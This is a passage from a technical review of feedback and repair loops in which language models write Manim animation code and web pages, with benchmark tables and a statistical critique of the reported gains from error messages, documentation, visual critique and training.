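If the first draft fails to render, the model receives the request, its draft and the last ten lines of the error log, and writes a new program. Keeping only ten lines shortens the prompt, and the last line normally contains the actual error. Silva and colleagues acknowledge that this may sometimes remove useful information.

With documentation switched on, the system also lists the Manim calls in the draft and searches for each one in the library's source code comments, using the name lookup described in the previous section. It copies only the parameter details, not the examples.

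Suppose the request is for a half-transparent blue disc, and the model writes:

```python
from manim import *

class Disc(Scene):
    def construct(self):
        disc = Circle(radius=2)
        disc.set_fill(BLUE, alpha=0.5)
        self.play(Create(disc))
```

If a model passes `alpha` to `set_fill`, which has no such parameter, the render fails. The error message names `alpha` but not the correct parameter. The documentation for `set_fill` lists `opacity`, so a model that receives it can correct the call without guessing. Silva and colleagues show a real case in which Qwen 3 Coder 30B replaced an invented parameter with the correct one after receiving the documentation.

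As with the invented `statistics.average`, name lookup would not help if the draft used `ShowCreation`, an older name for `Create`.

The stopping check is only whether the program renders, so a program that draws the disc off-screen never comes back for revision.

### Scores for the nine combinations

Averaged over the 17 models, every combination with a loop beat every combination without one. The table gives mean visual similarity, with mean render success in brackets.

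| Version | No loop | Renderer errors | Errors and documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 34.3 (38.2) | 41.7 (46.6) | 43.4 (48.6) |
| After SFT | 37.6 (41.2) | 42.8 (47.3) | 45.0 (49.6) |
| After SFT and RL | 36.8 (40.4) | 44.2 (48.8) | 45.5 (50.2) |

A round of correction using renderer errors raised visual similarity by 5.2 to 7.4 points, and documentation added another 1.3 to 2.2. Training alone added about 3 points. Silva and colleagues conclude that RL makes models more responsive to feedback, since the RL versions score lower than the SFT versions without a correction loop but higher with one. The differences in favor of RL are small, though, and with 100 requests and 17 models, two of these means can easily differ by a point or more by chance.

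The averages hide large differences between models. The next table uses the same format for four of them.

| Model | Version | No loop | Renderer errors | Errors and documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 Coder 30B | Untrained | 59.2 (66) | 74.5 (83) | 77.7 (87) |
| | After SFT | 63.2 (70) | 82.2 (90) | 80.8 (89) |
| | After SFT and RL | 61.7 (68) | 80.6 (89) | 83.0 (92) |
| GPT-4.1 | Untrained | 68.6 (77) | 76.9 (86) | 81.9 (92) |
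| Qwen 3 4B | Untrained | 26.3 (29) | 33.5 (37) | 25.2 (28) |
| | After SFT | 28.4 (31) | 35.8 (40) | 31.9 (35) |
| | After SFT and RL | 28.4 (31) | 29.8 (33) | 30.2 (33) |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | Untrained | 12.8 (14) | 14.3 (16) | 14.3 (16) |
| | After SFT | 16.1 (18) | 15.8 (18) | 12.6 (14) |
| | After SFT and RL | 10.7 (12) | 17.2 (19) | 20.5 (23) |

For Qwen 3 Coder 30B, Silva and colleagues also tried three rounds with documentation. The RL version's render success rose from 92 to 94 per cent and its visual similarity from 83.0 to 85.7, the highest scores in the study. The untrained version gained 2 points in render success and the SFT version gained 3. As in the earlier experiments, most of the benefit came in the first round.

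With three rounds each, the best Qwen model and GPT-4.1 both reached 94 per cent render success, and Qwen led by 2.9 points in visual similarity. With one round each, both reached 92 per cent and Qwen led by 1.1 points. The paper's conclusion gives Qwen larger leads, of 3.8 points in visual similarity and 2 points in render success, because it compares Qwen after three rounds with GPT-4.1 after one. Qwen's lead over equal rounds is small, but it is still a good result for a model that Silva and colleagues trained on a single graphics card.

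The experiment also lacks a resampling control, in which the model would write a new draft without seeing the error, so part of the gain from renderer errors may come from the second attempt itself. Untrained Qwen 3 Coder 30B failed on 34 requests without a loop. Feedback from renderer errors raised its score by 17 points, equivalent to repairing half of those failures. If new drafts succeeded on a third of the failed requests, resampling alone would raise render success from 66 to 77 per cent.

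Comparing errors alone with errors plus documentation avoids this problem, because the model gets one extra attempt either way. This is the fairest comparison in the study and the one relevant to whether documentation is worth adding.

### Does documentation overwhelm small models?

Silva and colleagues found that documentation generally helped models with about 7 billion parameters or more, while models below 4 billion sometimes did better when given only the errors. They suggest that dense API information can take up most of the available context and overwhelm a small model.

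The render results support the claim about larger models. The table counts the outcomes of adding documentation to the renderer errors, with three comparisons per model, one for each version.

| Models | Render success rose | Unchanged | Fell | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 models, 0.5B to 4B | 7 | 4 | 10 | −0.5 |
| 10 models, 7B to 30B | 23 | 2 | 5 | +3.6 |

Among the larger models, rises outnumber falls by more than four to one, and the mean gain is about three times its standard error. The small models are split almost evenly, with 10 falls and 7 rises. The split for visual similarity is also nearly even, with 11 falls and 9 rises.

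The individual changes in small models are also about as large as chance would produce. If two runs with n requests each have render success p₁ and p₂, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

With 100 requests and both rates near 20 per cent, the standard error of the difference is 5.7 points, so two runs of an identical system could easily differ by ten points. The formula treats the runs as independent, which somewhat overstates the error because every run used the same requests. Across the 21 comparisons for small models, the formula gives a root-mean-square difference of 5.8 points from chance alone, compared with an actual figure of 4.9.

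Only one small model, Ministral 3 3B after SFT, changed by more than two standard errors, rising from 22 to 35 per cent. The largest fall was in untrained Qwen 3 4B, from 37 to 28 per cent, or 1.4 standard errors. In 21 comparisons, about one change of more than two standard errors should occur by chance.

The results contain no clear sign that documentation harms small models, although an average loss of up to about 3 points would still fit the data. A simpler reason why documentation did so little for these models is that they rarely repaired anything. In the next table, a program counts as repaired if it renders after the round, and the repair rate α is estimated from the group averages.

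| Models | Render success, no loop | With errors | With errors and documentation | α, errors | α, errors and documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B to 4B | 21.2% | 24.2% | 23.7% | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 7B to 30B | 53.0% | 63.9% | 67.5% | 0.23 | 0.31 |

The small models fixed only about one in 25 failed drafts even when the prompt contained just their code and a short error message, so a longer prompt can't have caused the low rate. Adding parameter lists can do little to help or hurt a model that can't act on ten lines of error log.

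The size threshold is also less exact than "above 7B" suggests. The study includes no models between 4 and 7 billion parameters, so the change could come anywhere in that gap. The gains don't keep growing with size, either. Qwen 3 8B and Ministral 3 8B gained 6 to 7 points on average, the 30-billion-parameter model gained 2, and SeedCoder 8B gained nothing. The 30-billion-parameter model is a mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network at a time. About 3 billion of its parameters are active for each token, so the amount of computation per token doesn't by itself explain why small models have trouble with feedback.

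Among small models, the choice of model matters more than the contents of the repair prompt. Untrained SeedCoder 8B rendered 67 per cent of the requests on its first draft. The best result from any model of 4 billion parameters or fewer, with any training and any repair loop, was 44 per cent.

### Falls that the loop cannot cause

Some scores in the study are lower with a loop than without one. LLaMA 3.2 3B after SFT rendered 18 of the 100 requests without a loop and 14 with a loop that supplied errors and documentation. Silva and colleagues treat such cases as a real decline, most likely caused by the documentation filling the context.

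If both conditions start from the same drafts, too much text cannot have caused the loss of four videos, because the algorithm never revises a draft that renders. The extra text could at most have prevented every repair.

The most likely explanation is that each condition started from new drafts. The algorithm begins by generating a draft, so running it separately for each condition would produce different drafts if the model's word choice is partly random. A difference of four between two sets of 100 drafts could easily arise by chance at this success rate. The renderer could also add some noise if it failed on a program it had previously accepted. The study's code is public, so others can check whether the conditions shared drafts.

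Like LLaMA 3.2 3B, other small models sometimes scored lower with a loop than without one. Across the 17 models, three versions and two kinds of loop, 9 of 102 scores were below the same version's score without a loop, all from models with 4 billion parameters or fewer. These drops are also consistent with random variation between drafts, which can easily outweigh the gain of about 3 points that a loop brought small models. Larger models gained 11 to 15 points.

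A fairer comparison would save one set of first drafts per model and have the model repair the same failed drafts with and without documentation. Any difference between the two results would then come only from the failed drafts, and no model could appear to lose programs that already worked.

### More videos, not closer ones

Average visual similarity rose from 34.3 for untrained models without feedback to 45.5 with RL and a loop that supplied errors and documentation. Nearly all of the increase comes from having more videos, rather than from the videos looking more like their references.

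A program that fails to render evidently scores zero or close to it. Untrained Qwen 2.5 0.5B, for example, rendered 7 of 100 requests and scored 6.3, so its 93 failures can have contributed next to nothing. The overall score V is then approximately the product of the share of programs that render, R, and the average similarity of the videos that exist, q:

$$V \approx Rq, \qquad q \approx \frac{V}{R}.$$

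Dividing the means in the first results table gives q for all nine combinations.

| Version | No loop | Renderer errors | Errors and documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| After SFT | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| After SFT and RL | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The ratio of visual similarity to render success hardly changes. If it had stayed at the untrained, no-loop level, the increase in render success alone would have raised visual similarity from 34.3 to 45.0, or 10.7 of the 11.2 points gained. For untrained models, the loop's entire effect on visual similarity comes from higher render success.

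This result is expected, since the loop can only add videos. The added videos seem to be about as close to their references as the others. In a comparison of untrained models with and without renderer errors, the extra programs averaged 0.89.

A steady ratio is weaker evidence about video quality, because it is almost the same for every model. It is 0.90 for untrained Qwen 2.5 0.5B and 0.89 for GPT-4.1. The small model may have succeeded only on the easiest requests, which would raise its score. Manim scenes also have a plain black background by default, so two quite different animations can share most of their pixels.

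In *ManimCode*, Liang and Liao (2026) ran other models on the same 100 requests and had Gemini 3.8 Flash score each rendered video from 1 to 5 for its content and presentation. Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-5.3 Flash both had a ratio of 0.89, but their videos scored 3.01 and 3.51 for quality. Visual similarity did not reflect this half-point difference, so a real improvement in quality could have gone unnoticed in the 17-model experiment.

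### Rerunning the 8-billion-parameter model

Liang and Liao also reran part of the experiment as a baseline for their own system, which uses rendered frames to revise programs. They ran the released version of SeedCoder 8B, trained with SFT and RL, first alone and then with its original documentation and repair loop of up to three rounds. They tested it on ManimBench and on ManimData-test, a set of 500 requests based on Wikipedia topics and programs shared online.

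| Test set | Measure | No loop | Errors and documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ManimBench | Render success | 67.0% | 73.0% |
| | Visual similarity | 59.9 | 65.0 |
| | Video quality (1–5) | 3.10 | 3.05 |
| ManimData-test | Render success | 49.8% | 56.6% |
| | Video quality (1–5) | 2.41 | 2.38 |

Render success also rose in the rerun, from 67 to 73 per cent with up to three rounds. Silva and colleagues had measured a rise from 72 to 77 per cent with one round. The rerun's starting point was 5 points lower, which is within the error for 100 requests but could also reflect different sampling settings or the slightly newer version of Manim. The gain on the larger test set was 6.8 points, so the loop's benefit is not confined to ManimBench.

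The average quality score fell slightly on both test sets. It covers only programs that rendered, so it could have fallen without any video getting worse. The loop had added 34 videos on ManimData-test and six on ManimBench. If the other videos were unchanged, the added ones averaged about 2.2 and 2.5, below the rest of their sets. These estimates are rough. When Liang and Liao had the same judge rescore a sample of videos a few weeks later, the averages moved by 0.02 to 0.03, about as much as some of the differences here. The scores at least showed no improvement, and the judge can tell good animations from poor ones.

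The rerun provides little evidence about the effect of documentation, because it had no condition in which the model received errors without documentation. In the original experiment, this version of SeedCoder rendered 77 per cent of requests whether or not it received documentation. The best model in the study, the RL version of Qwen 3 Coder 30B, was not available for a rerun because, according to Liang and Liao, Silva and colleagues have not released it.

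### Code scores and visual scores drift apart

Silva and colleagues also compared each program with the reference program, using a score that combines overlap in wording and syntax with similarity in meaning. Rankings of the models by this code score and by visual similarity agreed less when the models had a loop. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, fell from 0.82 without a loop to 0.73 with error feedback and 0.71 with documentation.

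They interpret this as a sign that models repair programs in unusual and less than ideal ways, writing code that differs from the reference code but produces a similar video. Some repairs may well be clumsy, but agreement between code scores and visual similarity would fall even if every repair were perfect. Changing `alpha` to `opacity` in the disc example alters one word, so the code score barely moves, while visual similarity rises from zero to perhaps 0.9. Since some models make many such repairs and others almost none, the loop changes how models rank by visual similarity but has little effect on their code scores.

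The fall also depends on the version of the model:

| Version | No loop | Renderer errors | Errors and documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| After SFT | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| After SFT and RL | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

For untrained models, agreement rose slightly. Each figure in this table is based on 17 models, and even the combined fall from 0.82 to 0.71 is only about 1.3 standard errors if the results are treated as independent, so the correlations are poor evidence about what kind of repairs the models made.

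The runs with three rounds provide more direct evidence. Compared with one round, the code score of Qwen 3 Coder 30B fell by 0.4 points in the untrained version and 0.7 in the SFT version, and rose by 0.5 in the RL version. If extra rounds made the code worse, the effect on this score was small. One published example suggests that feedback can instead improve the code. Qwen 3 Coder 30B tried to build a shape itself in its first draft, then switched to one of Manim's ready-made shapes after receiving feedback.

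### Test scenes from the manual

The reference programs in ManimBench come largely from Manim's documentation, and Liang and Liao found that 85 of the 100 test programs nearly duplicate examples there. Most of the models were probably trained on those pages, so a high score may partly reflect memorization. That would affect all three conditions, but it could make repair look easier than it would be for a new animation, because an error message may be enough to make a model reproduce an example it has partly memorized.

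Silva and colleagues left examples out of the retrieved documentation to keep the prompt short. This was lucky, because retrieving whole pages would often have given the model a program almost identical to the reference.

A good video can also get an unfairly low visual similarity score if the request leaves the colour or layout open, because it may look quite different from the reference video in the manual. Render success doesn't have this problem, which is another reason to rely on it when comparing the conditions.

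All the trained models ran with their weights compressed to 4 bits each, to fit on a graphics card with 32 gigabytes of memory, and they might do better at full precision. Compression often degrades small models more than large ones, so it may have widened the gap between them, and a 4-billion-parameter model at full precision might repair more than one draft in 25. ManimBench also contains only short scenes. Programs for long, scripted videos contain many more calls, and looking up every one would fill much more of the prompt.

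## Revising code by looking at what it draws

The loops in the 17-model experiment stop as soon as a program renders, so they don't correct a video in which a label covers a formula or half a diagram lies outside the frame. To fix such a fault, a system has to detect it in the picture and then work out which line of code caused it, without an error message to help with either step.

Such faults are common. Liang and Liao collected 13,768 Manim programs from public datasets, all of which rendered as released. They had Qwen3.8-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, review and revise each program, with a limit of ten renders. Only 31 per cent of the programs reached their quality threshold, a mean review score of 3.75 out of 5.

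### What code can measure and what needs a look

Some visual faults are a matter of arithmetic. Manim stores the position and size of every object, so a layout checker can compare the rectangles around them without looking at an image. A simplified version for Manim's frame, which is 14.22 units wide and 8 high with its origin in the centre, looks like this:

```python
from itertools import combinations

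def layout_faults(boxes, width=14.22, height=8.0):
    for name, (left, right, bottom, top) in boxes.items():
        if max(-left, right) > width / 2 or max(-bottom, top) > height / 2:
            yield f"{name} leaves the frame"
    for (a, p), (b, q) in combinations(boxes.items(), 2):
        if (min(p[1], q[1]) > max(p[0], q[0])
                and min(p[3], q[3]) > max(p[2], q[2])):
            yield f"{a} overlaps {b}"
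```

The output includes the names of the objects involved, which a model can search for in the code. The checker in Liang and Liao's ManimCode system also reports labels that are too small to read.

ManimCode's checker measures positions only when the animation pauses, so it can miss overlaps that occur during motion. For example, two labels that swap places along a straight line overlap halfway but not at either end. In *See Before You Code*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) present OmniManim, a system that plans the layout before it writes any code. They train its planner to avoid overlaps at keyframes and also a quarter, half and three quarters of the way between them.

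Some overlaps are intentional, such as a number inside a circle. OmniManim therefore shows the flagged keyframes to a vision-language model, which can mark an overlap as intentional.

A model can't find a missing step or a wrong sum from the geometry. It has to look at the frames, and its critique may be wrong. *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* (2026) examined such critiques by hand for TikZ, a language for drawing diagrams. In most of the incorrect ones, the critiquing model described things that were not in the image or the instruction, or misunderstood the instruction. Most revisions left the quality unchanged, mainly because the Qwen model revising the code failed to apply the feedback.

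*Coding with Eyes* (2026) separates finding faults from fixing them in programs with graphical interfaces. Letting the debugging model see the interface raised the share of tasks solved from 24.8 to 27.6 per cent. Also giving the fixing model a screenshot of the bug raised it only to 28.3 per cent, because screenshots helped with visual errors but not much with faulty logic. *LiveWorkspace* (2026), a system that turns screenshots into web pages, tries to make fixes easier by linking each visual difference to a location in the code.

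### How ManimCode revises a video

In ManimCode, one 4-billion-parameter model plays three roles. As Writer, it searches a collection of 2,219 short documentation entries, called API cards, and drafts a program with the ten best matches in its prompt. The renderer then runs the draft. If the draft crashes, the model acts as Reviser and rewrites the whole program using the error message and newly retrieved cards.

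If the draft renders, the layout checker lists any geometric faults, and the model then acts as the Reviewer, using the request, the code and eight evenly spaced frames. It scores the video from 1 to 5 on match to the request, completeness, visual clarity and quality of motion, and writes a critique for the Reviser. The median video in the training data lasts 16.7 seconds, so its frames are about two seconds apart and a brief overlap may not appear in any of them.

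The loop saves the best version so far and replaces it only if a new version has a higher mean score and its scores for matching the request and for completeness each fall by no more than 0.5. Without that second condition, the Reviser could remove an overlap by deleting half the content. The next revision normally starts from the latest version, even if an earlier one scored higher.

The loop stops early if the mean score is above 4.0, every score is above 3.5, and a second review with different frames confirms the result. Otherwise it continues until it has used ten renders. The same limit applies during data construction and when the finished model is in use. A request that uses all ten renders needs roughly 30 model calls, since each render involves writing search queries, writing a program and, if the program runs, reviewing the video.

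Liang and Liao built their training data, ManimData, with the same loop but with Qwen3.8-27B in every role. They started from 42,507 requests and public programs and kept 24,034 records that met the quality threshold and did not overlap with the test sets. The first version was also the final one in only 13 per cent of these records.

During SFT, the 4B model learned to write the final program directly from the request, repair crashes, review frames and make the kinds of revision that had raised the review score. RL then trained the Reviser on the 4B model's own failures, with eight attempts at each. If the original had crashed, a revision earned a reward for rendering, adjusted for its content. If the original had rendered, Qwen3.8-27B compared the old and new videos once in each order, and the revision earned a positive reward only if it won both comparisons.

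### What looping, retrieval and training each add

The table shows render success as a percentage and video quality on the 1–5 scale, scored by Gemini 3.8 Flash, which is not used in the loop.

| Version of the 4B model | ManimData-test, render success | Quality | ManimBench, render success | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, single pass | 7.0 | 2.34 | 31.0 | 3.01 |
| Untrained, loop | 52.6 | 2.48 | 82.0 | 3.00 |
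| After SFT, single pass | 64.4 | 2.82 | 81.0 | 3.29 |
| After SFT, loop | 88.6 | 2.89 | 92.0 | 3.45 |
| After SFT and RL, loop | 96.6 | 2.94 | 97.0 | 3.44 |

The three versions with a loop had the same retrieval and budget, so the differences between them can be attributed to training. On ManimData-test, SFT raised render success by 36 percentage points, and RL raised it by another 8.

The rise from 7.0 to 52.6 per cent is harder to interpret. The untrained model received no API cards in its single pass on ManimData-test, so the difference combines the effects of documentation, error messages, visual critique and up to nine more attempts. Extra attempts alone could matter a great deal. If every request had a 7 per cent chance of success, ten independent drafts would produce at least one video for

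$$1 - 0.93^{10} = 0.52$$

of the requests, almost exactly the loop's result. The real figure would be lower, because requests vary in difficulty. Liang and Liao tested neither ten independent drafts nor a single pass by the untrained model with cards.

The SFT model gives a better estimate of what the loop adds. With the loop, its render success rose by 24 points on ManimData-test and 11 on ManimBench. If its single pass included cards, as its training examples did, none of that gain came from retrieval before the first draft. Some of it may still have come from fresh cards during revision and from the extra attempts.

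Video quality improved mainly through SFT. With the loop on, SFT raised it by 0.41 and 0.45 points on the two test sets. The loop changed it by +0.14 and −0.01 for the untrained model and by +0.07 and +0.16 after SFT. RL made no clear difference to quality, although its rewards included direct comparisons of old and new videos.

These averages probably understate how much visual revision helped the SFT model, because they cover only programs that rendered. On ManimData-test, the loop added 121 videos to the 322 from the single pass. If the scores of those 322 had stayed the same, the new videos would need to average about 3.1 to produce the observed mean. Requests that failed at first are unlikely to yield better videos than those that succeeded immediately, so the loop probably improved some of the 322 as well. The study did not test a loop that repaired crashes but skipped the visual review,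 which would have settled the question.

Training a model on revised programs can give its first drafts some of the benefit of revision. Liang and Liao trained two Writers on the same 8,416 requests, one with the original public programs and the other with the revised versions. In a single pass on ManimData-test, the Writer trained on revised programs had a render success rate of 63.2 per cent, compared with 57.2 per cent for the other, and a quality score of 2.86, compared with 2.65.

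ManimCode's lead over much larger models partly reflects its extra attempts and its use of cards. GPT-4o rendered 60.2 per cent of the ManimData-test requests with one attempt and no cards. Some larger models drew better videos when their code rendered. GLM-5.3 Flash scored 3.18 for quality and Qwen3.8-27B scored 3.09, though on fewer and perhaps easier requests. In a blind comparison of 36 pairs of videos from this test set, a person preferred Qwen3.8-27B's video 23 times and ManimCode's 11 times.

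A fairer test of render success used two existing systems that make long educational videos, with the same lecture plans and ten renders per scene. When ManimCode replaced the untrained 4B model as the scene writer, the number of completed videos rose from 19 to 107 out of 117 in one system and from 53 to 239 out of 239 in the other.

### Better first drafts against more critique

Li and colleagues compared OmniManim with direct generation and with Self-Refine, the critique-and-revise method from 2023. For 500 teaching requests, the table gives final render success, then layout quality, both scored from 0 to 1.

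| Model | Direct generation | Self-Refine | OmniManim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.93 / 0.78 | 0.96 / 0.83 | 0.99 / 0.93 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.36 / 0.18 | 0.43 / 0.28 | 0.95 / 0.89 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.42 / 0.22 | 0.48 / 0.39 | 0.93 / 0.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.37 / 0.19 | 0.44 / 0.31 | 0.90 / 0.84 |

Self-Refine improved on direct generation every time, but by much less than OmniManim did. Every method, including direct generation, had one repair attempt, so the difference between the first two columns understates the value of revision. OmniManim also included extra training for the three open models, but not for GPT-5.4.

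With Qwen3-14B, adding the layout planner to the basic system raised layout quality from 0.48 to 0.82 without training. Planning avoids many faults that the repair step would otherwise have to find and fix. In the full system, which also had training, a single patch corrected its target in 78 per cent of test failures.

Documentation may also improve the first draft, though the evidence is weak. In *ManimAgent*, Jiang, Cai and colleagues (2026) had people judge the first-attempt videos of a system that animates sections of scientific papers. The raters called 68.5 per cent usable without documentation and 82.1 per cent with it, but they agreed with each other no more often than expected by chance. Two nearly identical conditions without documentation also differed by 6.5 percentage points.

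### A fault that moves around

In one of Liang and Liao's examples, the loop goes back and forth between two faults. A list of transactions overlaps a progress bar. The first revision moves the list down, which clears the bar but pushes the list past the bottom of the frame. The second moves the list back up, so it overlaps the bar again.

To see why this happens, suppose the lower edge of the bar is at −1 and the list is 3.4 units tall. The frame ends at −4, so only 3 units of space remain below the bar.

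```python
items.next_to(bar, DOWN)   # clears the bar, but ends at -4.65
items.to_edge(DOWN)        # fits the frame, but starts at -0.10

items.scale_to_fit_height(2.6)
items.next_to(bar, DOWN)   # runs from -1.25 to -3.85
```

The list is taller than the space, so moving it up or down can't solve the problem. The code has to shrink the list or show fewer items. The Reviser gets only the current program and the feedback on it, so after the first move its prompt no longer mentions the old overlap.

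In the actual example, the Reviewer scored the second revision lower than the first, so the loop kept the first. This avoided a worse result, but the user still got a list that ran off the screen. The rule can only choose among the versions the Reviser writes, and none of them fixed both faults.

### When the judge picks the wrong version

Keeping the best version also depends on recognising it. To see how much accuracy matters, call a video correct if it has no serious fault, and suppose a judge picks the better of the old and new versions with probability a. It then accepts a fraction a of the repairs and 1 − a of the harmful revisions. The repair rate becomes aα, the damage rate becomes (1 − a)β, and the share of correct videos approaches

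$$\frac{a\alpha}{a\alpha + (1-a)\beta}.$$

For the unfavourable loop from the first section, with α = 0.05 and β = 0.10, this gives:

| Judge's accuracy | Effective repair rate | Effective damage rate | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judge, latest version kept | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.025 | 0.050 | 0.33 |
| 77% | 0.039 | 0.023 | 0.63 |
| 85% | 0.043 | 0.015 | 0.74 |
| 94% | 0.047 | 0.006 | 0.89 |

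A good judge can make a harmful loop useful, while one that guesses only slows the decline to the same limit.

Yang, Hong and colleagues (2025) measured the last three accuracies in *UI2Code^N* by asking models which of two web pages looked more like a target screenshot. OpenAI's o4-mini agreed with people in 77 per cent of cases, GPT-5 in 85 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 94 per cent. The choice of judge therefore matters even when there is a target to compare with.

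Educational animations are harder to judge because they usually have no target to compare against. Liang and Liao had a member of their team compare 98 pairs of videos without knowing which system had made them. When Gemini's quality scores differed by at least 0.5, the person preferred the video Gemini scored higher in 79 per cent of the pairs where both had a preference. When the scores differed by less than 0.25, they agreed in only 29 per cent of 14 pairs, which is compatible with guessing.

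Revisions often make small changes, so many of a loop's decisions are probably between similar videos, where the judge is least reliable. One wrong choice between similar videos does little harm, but after a series of them the loop can go through many revisions without improving anything. ManimCode makes these choices with its own 4B Reviewer, but Liang and Liao compared only the larger Gemini judge with a person.

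ManimAgent has the same problem. It allows up to two retries after a crash and up to two visual revisions, then returns the version with the highest visual score. On 37 videos, its reviewer's pass-or-fail verdicts matched people's in 49 per cent of cases, and its scores had a correlation of −0.17 with theirs. The human raters also disagreed with each other, so no reviewer could have matched them closely. Jiang and colleagues sensibly use the scores only to run the system, not as evidence of its quality.

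The highest score also becomes less trustworthy as the number of versions grows. If ten versions are equally good and the reviewer's scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.3, the highest score will be about 0.46 above the true value on average. ManimCode's second review reduces the risk of stopping because of a lucky score.

### Web pages that get worse with revision

*Rubrics as Visual-Repair Context for Self-Evolving UI-to-Code Generation* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest case of visual feedback lowering quality. Models reproduced web pages from screenshots, compared the results with the targets and revised them. On Design2Code, a set of real pages, GPT-5.2's revisions scored below its first drafts in all 15 rounds and finished 2.7 points lower on a 100-point scale. GPT-5.4 gained 0.8 points in the first round but finished 1.8 points below its first drafts.

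The parts of a web page depend on each other, so widening one box may push another out of place. Xiong and colleagues call this visual repair coupling. In one example, the model tried to attach a grey bar to the right part of the page, but the revision also changed the page's scale, the bar's length and the background colour of another area.

Their remedy is to have the model list several differences from the target, choose the most important one and revise the code to fix only that one. The model also keeps a list of its earlier choices so that it doesn't choose the same difference again. The table gives Design2Code scores for five of the six models, as judged by GPT-5.2.

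| Model | First draft | Ten ordinary rounds | Ten rounds, one fault at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86.9 | 85.8 | 87.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4 | 83.9 | 87.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.0 | 83.3 | 83.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 79.6 | 81.3 | 81.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.3 | 73.6 | 75.0 |

Ordinary revision helped the models with the weakest first drafts and harmed those with the best, as expected from the repair and damage rates. Fixing one fault at a time removed the losses, but the two GPT models still gained less than a point over their first drafts. GPT-5.2 also fell from 5.59 to 5.43 out of 7 on a separate rating of layout, text and other aspects.

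Keeping the best version would help here only if the first draft remained a candidate, because GPT-5.2's best round of ordinary revision averaged 84.6, below the first draft's 86.4.

Yang and colleagues got steadier gains from a 9-billion-parameter model trained to revise pages. The share of real pages that scored at least 80 out of 100 rose from 66 to 74 per cent as the amount of revision increased over five settings. On simpler synthetic pages, it rose from 92 to 97 per cent in one step and then stopped rising. A revision improved the score of 74.5 per cent of pages that began below 80, but only 53.1 per cent of the rest. Some of that difference may be due to chance, because a page with an unluckily low score will tend to score higher the next time even if it hasn't improved.

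Visual critique can also keep helping for several rounds. *Vision-Guided Iterative Refinement for Frontend Code Generation* (2026) found that the pages' appearance improved in every round, while revising without a critique added little. Code quality declined slightly as appearance improved.

A model may not need to see a web page to fix faults in its behaviour. A button that does nothing can look fine in a screenshot. In *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a critic reads only the code and the requirements. Before any training, one revision based on its critique raised the score on a test of whether web pages work from 30.2 to 32.8 for a 9-billion-parameter model and from 39.3 to 47.1 for a 27-billion-parameter model.

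## Which models can use feedback, and what training changes

Training can raise a loop's final score in two ways. The model may write better first drafts, which leave less to repair, or it may get better at repairing the drafts that fail. Let p be the share of first drafts that are correct, and ρ the share of failed drafts that the whole loop repairs. If the loop never revises a correct program, the final share correct is

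$$F = p + (1-p)\rho.$$

A model with p = 0.30 and ρ = 0.20 has F = 0.44. Training can increase F to 0.56 either by raising p to 0.45 or by raising ρ to 0.37, with the other value unchanged. The model gets better at revising only if ρ rises.

Even a higher ρ doesn't prove that the model uses its feedback. Each round is also another attempt, and a model that has learned to write better code or to vary its programs will succeed more often on later attempts regardless of the error message.

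### Feedback from the wrong problem

One way to check whether a model uses feedback is to replace the real feedback with feedback from an unrelated problem. *RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng et al., 2024) introduced this control for models trained to revise code. When a program fails, the system picks another problem, runs an incorrect solution to it, and shows the model the resulting errors. A model working on `count_long` might read that its program returned 15 for the input "3 5" when the test expected 8. The number of attempts and the format of the messages stay the same, and the loop still stops when the program passes its own visible tests. If the model repairs as many programs this way as with real feedback, it isn't using the content of the messages.

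Comparing real feedback with random feedback can overstate the benefit of real feedback, because a model that acts on a false message may make its program worse. Telling the model only that its program is wrong avoids this problem. Verma compared that minimal message with real test output in five untrained models of 1.3 to 7 billion parameters. The real output added at most 2.6 percentage points, and no difference was significant. İşcan found that real test values helped very small models more than generic advice did, but in follow-up experiments, execution traces did no better than text of the same shape with no useful content.

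### Training on whole conversations

Gehring and colleagues tested whether RL could teach a model to use feedback. They trained Llama models on CodeContests, a set of competition problems, allowing up to three attempts at each. After a failed attempt, they showed the model which visible tests had failed and how. The typical problem in their evaluation sets has only one visible test.

Once a program passes the visible tests, or the attempts run out, the reward depends on the hidden tests. The model gets 1 if the final program passes every test and −1 if it fails any. A reply without valid code gets a penalty of 0.2, and a further penalty discourages the model from moving too far from its starting point. Because the hidden tests count, the model can't earn the reward by copying expected outputs from the feedback.

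The table gives the percentage of problems solved with a budget of three programs, spent either on three independent drafts or on one loop.

| Model | Problems | Drafts, before training | Loop, before training | Drafts, after training | Loop, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | CodeContests | 11.8 | 10.5 | 9.7 | 16.0 |
| | HumanEval+ | 65.3 | 63.9 | 67.5 | 69.5 |
| | MBPP+ | 58.3 | 60.5 | 57.0 | 63.1 |
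| Llama 3.1 70B | CodeContests | 26.2 | 27.4 | 30.3 | 40.1 |
| | HumanEval+ | 73.2 | 75.0 | 78.6 | 80.4 |
| | MBPP+ | 66.9 | 70.2 | 67.6 | 72.2 |
| GPT-4o | CodeContests | 25.3 | 24.3 | – | – |
| | HumanEval+ | 82.8 | 80.7 | – | – |
| | MBPP+ | 68.8 | 71.7 | – | – |

Before training, the loop scored one or two points lower than independent drafts in four of the nine comparisons, including two with GPT-4o. In those cases, using the budget for new drafts would have worked at least as well as revising, but this doesn't show that revision made the first drafts worse.

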